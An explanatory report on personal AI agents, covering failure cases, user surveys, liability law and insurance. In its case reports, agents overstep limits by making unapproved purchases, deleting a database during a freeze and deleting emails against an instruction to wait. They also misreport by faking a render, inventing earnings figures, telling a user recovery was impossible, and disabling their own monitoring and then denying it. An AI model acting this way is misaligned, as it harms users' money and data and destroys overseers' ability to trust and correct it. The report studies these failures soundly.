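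In one project, a client asked GPT-5.5 for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The agent's 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have been impressed. To discover the fake, a reviewer had to open the 3D file in the right program, which the automated judge couldn't do reliably.

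Someone approving a request on a phone is in a similar position, because they usually have only the agent's summary. Having another agent do the check helps only if that agent opens the original documents and doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better human work, and Seymour Cash approved about eight of every nine requests.

### First impressions of personal agents

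Reviews by individual users are weaker evidence, but they cover what these records leave out, such as whether an agent is pleasant to have around. Ortiz was delighted by her dot's unprompted messages, and Voorhees liked being asked for permission, but both were describing early impressions. Permission requests are still informative at that stage, and a user might like them less after many requests for access to the same calendar.

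A short trial is especially bad at revealing missed messages. If an agent overlooks one important email a month on average, there is about a 90% chance that it will overlook none during a three-day trial. Even if it does overlook one, the reviewer has to find the email independently to notice the mistake, and people who enjoy having an agent read their mail may not be reading it very closely themselves.

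Newer models may make impressions harder to interpret. Before Claude Fable 5.2 was released, the writer Ethan Mollick gave it a single loosely worded request to make something impressive for his readers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the result to be at the level of a human expert, but says the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. They will also be harder for users to catch, since a slightly poor choice of internet plan is harder to check than a made-up payment account.

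## Case reports of agents that failed the people they worked for

A case report describes one failure, from the user's request to whatever the company changed afterwards. It can show causes that a success rate can't, such as a confirmation that never appeared or a permission the user had forgotten. The report usually comes from the person affected or the company that sold the agent, and neither is neutral.

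### A dozen eggs

In early 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. He didn't consider at the time that the logins also gave Operator access to the credit cards saved in those accounts.

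OpenAI's Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart and had a carton of eggs delivered to his door without asking him, although OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before buying anything. The order cost $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

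OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to send confirmations, which implies that Fowler's case wasn't the only one. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask. This suggests that the model partly determined when a confirmation appeared. If so, the misunderstanding that led to the purchase could also have kept the model from asking for confirmation.

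### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, which, according to Dhaka Stream, held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

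Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands when Lemkin questioned it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as saying that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and panicked. These statements are weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked what went wrong will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

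The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, and at first he seemed to believe it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin eventually tried it against the agent's advice and recovered his data, according to the technology blogger Jack Vanlightly. An undo feature limits the damage from an error only if the user knows about it, and Lemkin had asked the agent that made the error whether he could recover his data.

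Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that the company apologised and began separating development databases from those used by live apps. Once they are separate, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only a test copy.

### The instruction to wait

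Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, ran an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. For weeks it had worked well on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete them.

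According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue's explanation is that the larger inbox filled the context window, the harness compacted the history, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is credible, since experiments have found that compaction can silently drop constraints, but it is her own reconstruction. Another user suspected that OpenClaw's standing instructions to be proactive were to blame. Yue replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find, though she might have missed something. Both explanations could be right, since losing the instruction to wait would matter most if an instruction to be proactive had survived.

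Her weeks of testing were sensible, but the test inbox may never have filled the context window. If it didn't, no number of successful runs on it would show how the agent behaves after compaction.

The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Even if the harness saved that promise, a summary could drop it like any other instruction.

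### Balances, bookings and private messages

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than two dozen internal Meta posts, many of them from a group where employees report faults. Muse, Meta's AI agent, had sent employees messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. One man was using it to follow fishing weather and tides when it told him he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending him someone else's details.

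*An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) describes two more of the posts. One employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had offered to message a seller about a coffee table, in what the employee called "not my conversation".

The employees suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts, but nobody has established this. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations (content the model had made up), which Meta had already addressed. In early November, a member of the Muse team had told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that the model seemed to invent messages in response, often about money or security. Ma (2026) writes in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that the strange messages "were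 confirmed as hallucinations", but Paul reports that Reuters couldn't determine whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people.

The team member's explanation is plausible, because a model might write an update about a bank account if the harness prompts it for something worth telling the user when nothing has happened. Each user also has a separate virtual machine, which should make a mix-up between users less likely. But Sheasha explains that Muse sends some data out of that machine to run the model, so the separation doesn't rule one out. Meta could tell whether the model invented the balances in a given case by checking whether they were in the text the harness had given it. Outsiders may learn more from a multi-state investigation led by Montana, which has demanded documents on how Meta uses data from Muse users, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe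 into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

There is better evidence that Muse could read private messages. An employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she didn't recall connecting. A colleague replied that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters then tested this with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute. Muse retrieved Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone and through accessibility and screenshot tools on an Apple laptop. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

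Signal's encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but a notification displays the text after the phone has decrypted it. Meta's spokesperson told Fortune that users have to opt in to notification access on Android and confirm the Mac permissions twice, which conflicts with the colleague's claim about the default. Paul reports that the permissions dated from Muse's initial setup, so some users may have agreed to them without realising that they covered private messages. The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so their results show that it had access but not why it sent the employee a reminder. Apple has since given Mac users more control over how agents use their data, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading his chats in Apple's Messages app.

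Meta also told Fortune that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so some of the faults in the posts may never have reached customers. But at least one customer, Matt Robb, has reported something worse than an odd message. In September, he let Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup. The buyer came to the building and waited, and Robb said he learned of it only afterwards, when Muse told him. David Singleton of Meta said the company was investigating, and that in similar reports it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb's screenshots don't show whether he had approved the pickup without realising it. He has since told Muse to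 check with him before agreeing to another pickup, which is the same sort of instruction that Yue's agent apparently lost.

### Incidents that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI began publishing reports in September 2026 on agents that had acted against their developers' wishes. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. In one, a model had to answer a routine question about earnings in a California county. It couldn't find the figures, even after using login details without authorisation, so it made some up. In another, a model in training repeatedly left notes for later runs about concealing mistakes, including an instruction to be transparent "only if asked". An agent that loads its own notes every morning could carry such a habit from one day to the next.

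The total had reached 19 by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one of the newly reported incidents, during a test in June, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then dismissed the question on the grounds that the wallet's details were public and the money was "effectively abandoned".

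A few days later, OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A household equivalent would be an agent that permanently turns off fraud warnings when a user asks it to stop bank alerts from interrupting a meeting.

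These agents worked for OpenAI's researchers, mostly in training and tests, so their behaviour may differ from that of a finished product. The reports are still useful because OpenAI has records of the agents' reasoning and actions, while Fowler and Robb had only what appeared on their screens. Yet most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It learned of the June payment in September. Someone who relies on an agent's own summaries would probably take longer to discover such a failure.

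OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, extended its monitoring and improved its automated grading. In one case, the grader had marked some of an agent's answers correct even though the agent had bypassed a government website's access controls. Training on such grades can make agents more likely to bypass controls.

### Where each failure began

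These failures had different causes. An agent may misunderstand its situation (perception), misjudge what the user wants or allows (intent), fail to choose or revise its steps sensibly (planning), or take a wrong or forbidden step (action). The surrounding software can also lose an instruction, skip a check or grant too much access.

| Case | Kind of failure | Would a better model have helped? | Limit or undo that would have helped |
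|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | intent, then software | yes, by treating the request as a search | an account with no saved card |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | action and software | yes, by obeying the freeze | separate databases; rollback, which worked |
| Replit's agent says recovery is impossible | perception | yes | a restore button that doesn't involve the agent |
| OpenClaw deletes emails | software, if Yue is right | perhaps | read-only access; a recoverable trash folder |
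| Muse reports bank balances | perception if invented, software if leaked | only if invented | no message without a traceable source |
| Muse reads Signal messages | software | a little | notification access for chosen apps only |
| OpenAI's model invents earnings figures | planning | yes, by reporting that it found none | a check of each figure against its source |
| OpenAI's model uses a stranger's wallet | intent | yes | no means of payment beyond what the testers supplied |

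Several entries in the table are judgments. The Airbnb booking and the Marketplace pickup aren't included because too little is known about either. If Robb did approve the pickup, Muse's only mistake may have been asking in a way he didn't notice.

A model can't follow an instruction that the harness has removed from its context, so better instruction-following alone wouldn't have saved Yue's emails. A more capable model might have written a summary that kept the rule, or paused before deleting hundreds of messages even without the rule. If Muse did mix up two accounts, a better model would still have reported the wrong person's balance.

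Read-only access would have protected Yue's inbox whatever caused the failure. A big advantage of permission limits is that an engineer can set them without knowing why the model fails. But somebody has to foresee the harm. Fowler supplied his logins without thinking of the saved cards, and the Muse employee didn't realise that a notification setting exposed her sister's messages.

Undo is less widely useful. It restored Lemkin's database and could have restored the emails, but it can't help once a buyer knows Robb's address or Muse has read a Signal message. Yue also needed a stop command that worked from her phone, which is simpler than undo. The harness has to check for that command before every action and stop the agent without leaving the decision to the model.

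### How often it happens

A well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes show how it happened. One case is enough to refute the claim that a confirmation rule stops every unapproved purchase, or that an agent that has behaved well for weeks on a test account is safe on a real one. But the Operator case doesn't show how many purchases the agent confirmed correctly that week.

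Muse had passed 10 million downloads by mid-November, but its total numbers of actions and errors are not public. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people use it each day and it takes ten actions for each of them. It would make 1,000 errors a day at a success rate of 99.99% and 100,000 at 99%. Two dozen posts by Meta's employees are compatible with either rate. Several posts may also describe the same fault, and a group that exists to collect problems will contain few successes.

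An increase in reports is just as hard to interpret. If reports triple while use of agents quadruples, the error rate has fallen by a quarter, provided people still report the same share of errors. That share could easily change after users learn from a famous case what to look for.

Publicity also depends on who suffers the failure. Fowler had a newspaper column and Lemkin had an audience for his posts. Yue has a modest following, but Fortune (2026) describes her as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, because her job is to make AI systems safe. Someone with neither an audience nor a job in AI safety who lost 200 emails would probably have told a few friends.

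Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's reporting is voluntary. Its researcher Marcus Williams called one behaviour relatively infrequent because it had occurred 27 times in a training run, but readers can't calculate a rate without knowing the number of attempts in that run.

Users rarely complain about errors they don't notice, such as an overlooked internet bill, so even a complete count of complaints would leave out much of what can go wrong. To estimate how common these errors are, a company would have to take a random sample of users' tasks, with their consent, and have people check the original emails and bills for anything the agent missed.

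## What users, courts and insurers demand of such agents

Outsiders don't know how often personal agents make mistakes, but users still have to decide which tasks to give them, and someone has to pay when a task goes wrong.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and worries, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. The resulting report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, lists unreliability as the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values, but it never asked directly about reliability. Claude classified the answers, and people had 2.3 concerns on average.

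In 37% of interviews in the same study, people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced it themselves. One American complained of a "fact-check tax". But everyone in the study already used Claude, and the interviews covered AI in general, not agents that spend money. Unreliability was the most common complaint, but it may not be the one that matters most to people, because worry about jobs was the best predictor of how they felt about AI overall.

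### What people would hand over

The market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026 which of ten everyday tasks they would let an agent do without checking with them first. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, gives these results:

| Task done without approval | Would allow it |
|---|---|
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% |
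| Negotiate a lower bill | 19% |
| Manage a calendar | 17% |
| Make a restaurant reservation | 17% |
| Book flights or holidays | 8% |
| Make a purchase | 7% |
| None of the ten tasks | 50% |

People seem to apply something like the break-even formula, as they are more willing to let an agent do a task when a mistake would do less harm. Negotiating a bill is a partial exception, perhaps because people think of the saving and not the cancellation fee. Americans who answered the same questions were somewhat more willing, though 40% of them would not let an agent do any of the ten tasks.

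In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens what they would let AI do without human oversight. Of these, 28% said they would definitely or probably let it answer their calls and messages, and the same share would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. Support for letting AI negotiate was 52% among people who use AI at least daily and 8% among those who never use it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

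Other surveys of unapproved buying give very different answers. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving each purchase, according to the marketing agency Croud. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, cites Accenture research that puts the share at about one in ten, even though 74% of people in it claimed to trust such an agent more than their best friend. Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers whether they would let AI make the purchase decision, and no more than 11% were willing in any product category. Someone can sensibly accept automatic reorders of washing powder but refuse to let software choose a television, so a question that counts any purchase will produce a much higher number.

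Whether people would let an agent buy things for them also depends on the terms of the purchase. According to Retail Dive, about a third of American millennials would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget, and 42% would if they could return the purchase within seven days. The return option reduces the cost of a mistake without making the agent more accurate.

### Trust on paper and agents in use

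Estimates of how many people use agents vary just as much. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults use agentic AI. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) cites a survey by SEON, a fraud prevention company, in which 68% of respondents said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. The higher figure is hard to believe if "agent" means software that acts for its user, because the Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that only about half of US adults used chatbots of any kind. Many of SEON's respondents were probably counting ordinary chatbots.

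Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) has the best sample. NORC at the University of Chicago drew 4,073 US adults at random from a panel that includes households without internet access. Only 1% said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, and most of those described routine automation such as overdraft protection. The survey dates from autumn 2025, before Muse and dots existed, so nearly all respondents had to imagine using such an agent.

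In the survey, 31% of respondents were comfortable with an agent switching them to cheaper insurance or credit "without needing your approval each time", and 56% were uncomfortable. For routine purchases made this way, 64% were uncomfortable. When asked what would help, 45% chose approving each action beforehand, 44% chose full reimbursement for mistakes, 43% chose an easy undo and 39% chose knowing that someone had tested the agent for accuracy. People apparently care at least as much about what happens after an error as about how rare errors are. A quarter said nothing would make them comfortable.

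In surveys for the logistics company Radial, 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had done it, according to Chain Store Age. Limited availability explains some of the gap, since ChatGPT Wallet reached its first customers only in November. But Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, has access to such assistants and chooses not to use them. He told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love help with paying bills but doesn't trust Muse or dots with his email or bank details.

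### Who answers for the error

Consumer Reports also asked who should be most responsible if an agent made a financial decision without specific approval and the customer lost money. A third chose the financial company that provided the agent. Another 25% chose either that company or the technology company, depending on which was at fault, and 6% chose the customer.

In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate,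 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him, which the tribunal described as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the correct page, which the chatbot had linked to.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Its reasoning may also count against the owner of a personal agent. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to deal with customers. A user whose dot writes to a shop is in a position much like the airline's, with the shop in Moffatt's place.

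In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent took part, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether an action meets that condition can be disputed. A human assistant who exceeds their authority doesn't always bind their employer, but American agency law has generally treated a program as a tool of the person using it, and people are usually responsible for what they do with their tools.

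The 1999 act lets individuals cancel some orders they place by mistake with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the error. The drafters had in mind a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website. It is doubtful that the rule helps someone whose own agent made the error, and a shop with a confirmation page has a good argument that it gave a chance to correct the order.

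In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades in which programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it's much less clear whose knowledge would count when a language model picks the price.

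### California and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a guardrail for responsible use, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

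The law is narrow because it creates no new right to compensation. An injured person still needs a ground for suing, such as the ordinary duty of care that the California Senate Judiciary Committee sets out in its analysis of the bill. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. The word "used" extends the law to the people who use an agent, so if a dot cancels a neighbour's internet line by mistake and the neighbour sues, neither the dot's owner nor OpenAI can make the excuse.

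The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove, and companies can't exclude this liability in their terms. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In a state that misses the deadline, the older rules still apply, because a directive doesn't by itself bind private companies.

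Most of the mistakes that personal agents make fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own. A family could therefore claim under the directive if an agent wiped the only copy of their photographs, but not if it chose a worse internet plan or revealed a private message. Deleted emails would count only if they weren't used professionally and the deletion caused a loss, and there might be no loss to compensate if the user could restore them from a backup for free.

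OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week before the new rules begin. Under the directive, a software update that substantially modifies a product can count as placing a new product on the market, so lawyers may argue about which model update was substantial enough to bring dots under the new rules.

### What the user agrees to

Lawmakers and judges have mostly been taking excuses away from companies, but the companies' terms put much of the risk on users. OpenAI updated its rules for dots on 13 November, the day it launched ChatGPT Wallet. Its *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions dots take and the content they share. Users must also give clear instructions, set suitable limits, review actions and communications, and monitor their accounts. If a payment goes wrong, users must raise it promptly with the bank or payment provider.

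OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) add the usual protections for a software company. OpenAI provides its services "as is", without promising that they will be accurate or free of errors. It accepts no liability for indirect losses and limits its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the limit is $240. Disputes go to arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days of opening the account, though either side can use a small claims court. Customers can't join a class action. These limits apply only as far as local law permits, and users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland have separate terms.

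The one clause of Anthropic's terms that ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, reproduces has a similar slant. Under it, users should make sure they have the authority to grant access to another company's service, and that the company's terms allow it, before they instruct Claude to act there. Few users will read a shop's terms before sending an agent there, but they may have reason to, since some retailers ban AI agents from their platforms (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

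### A $300 router

Suppose an American user asks a dot what a new router would cost. The dot is signed in to an electronics shop that has the user's credit card on file, and it orders a $300 router. The custom rules don't stop it, and the separate check mistakenly concludes that the user wanted the order. The user finds out when the router arrives. This case resembles Fowler's egg order.

| Whom the user asks | What the user can ask for | Main obstacle |
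|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | a refund or damages | the terms make the user responsible and cap any payment |
| The shop | a return | no general federal right to return online purchases |
| The card issuer | reversal of the charge | the user gave the dot access to the account |

When an agent buys something by mistake, the best first step is to try returning it to the shop. The shop has done nothing wrong, since it received an ordinary order from the customer's own account, but many shops accept returns. If a shop charges a 15% restocking fee on a $300 order and return postage is $12, the mistake costs the user $57. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but exceptions include hotel bookings for fixed dates.

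If the shop refuses, the user may turn to the card issuer. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The user gave the dot a login to a shop with a saved card, which looks a lot like apparent authority, and received a router, which could count as a benefit. The rules for debit cards are less generous. A customer who gave someone else the means of access generally has no protection until they tell the bank to stop accepting payments from that person. Both sets of rules refer to a "person", and it isn't settled how they apply to software. The issuer could also reverse a charge for goods that never came or weren't as agreed, but the router arrived and matches the dot's order.

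Many users may expect more from their card than this. In a poll that Visa commissioned, trust in purchases by agents rose to 61% when Visa secured the transaction. But securing a payment mainly protects against thieves and leaked card numbers, and here the dot used the right card on its owner's behalf.

That leaves OpenAI, which might refund the money out of goodwill, as companies often do after an embarrassing mistake. If it doesn't, the user could go to small claims court and argue that the dot didn't follow its instructions. Even if the user won, the cap might limit the award to $240. If the purchase had gone through the Wallet, the user would have had to confirm it first. That would have made the mistake much less likely, but a claim that the purchase was unauthorised would almost certainly have failed.

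### What insurers will cover

Most insurance for AI errors protects businesses, so the router's owner is unlikely to have any. Even for businesses, the insurance industry has begun to write exclusions for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had earlier drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. Insurers don't have decades of claims for agents, as they do for car accidents, to help them set prices, and a faulty update to one popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

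Other insurers cover this risk. Munich Re has insured AI products since 2018 against performing below a level it agrees with each customer. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a system performs worse than expected. In Armilla's example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, which triples its errors. The original 5% of errors, which would normally include a single unwanted router, wouldn't trigger the policy because the insurer and the customer expected them from the start.

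The closest thing to a required standard is AIUC-1, from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance. It calls for controls and regular outside testing, for example of made-up answers and unsafe tool calls. It doesn't set one success rate for all agents. That seems sensible because the consequences of an error vary so widely, but it means users can't get a figure such as 99.9% from insurers.

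### Better agents or more prompts?

One view is that liability makes agents more reliable, because a company that pays for mistakes has a reason to prevent them and is far more able to do so than a user. The opposing view is that it mostly leads companies to add approval prompts, because a user who has tapped "approve" is easier to blame.

A provider that has to pay for its agent's errors can reduce its losses by making the agent more reliable or by asking the user to approve each action. Suppose an agent takes 30 unattended actions a month, succeeds on 99% of them, and each error costs $300. Expected losses are $90 a month, far more than a $20 subscription would cover. Raising reliability to 99.9% would cut the losses to $9, and so would a prompt before every action if users catch 90% of the errors. The prompts cost the provider almost nothing, but if each review takes a dollar's worth of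 the user's attention, the user is $30 a month worse off than with the more reliable agent.

Approval prompts also work less well if people stop reading them, and usage records don't show how many have. A rule that made providers pay for errors even when the user had approved the action would remove their incentive to use prompts to avoid liability. But it would also give users less reason to check, and providers might raise prices or refuse to let agents buy anything expensive.

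In the Radial surveys, 53% of consumers would require a confirmation prompt before any purchase, so prompts are not only a way of shifting blame. Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases, which would mean fewer confirmations. If OpenAI's terms stay the same, users would then be responsible for purchases they had less chance to stop.

Surveys can't determine how often people would accept that bargain after an agent had saved them money for a year, or after it had lost them some. Courts may take a long time to settle the remaining questions, because most mistakes are too small to sue over and arbitration is usually private. One such question would arise if a user approved a $55 internet plan and the agent's request had left out the $120 cancellation fee. OpenAI's terms would still make the user responsible for reviewing the action, so a court would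 have to decide whether someone can meaningfully review a fee that the agent never showed them.
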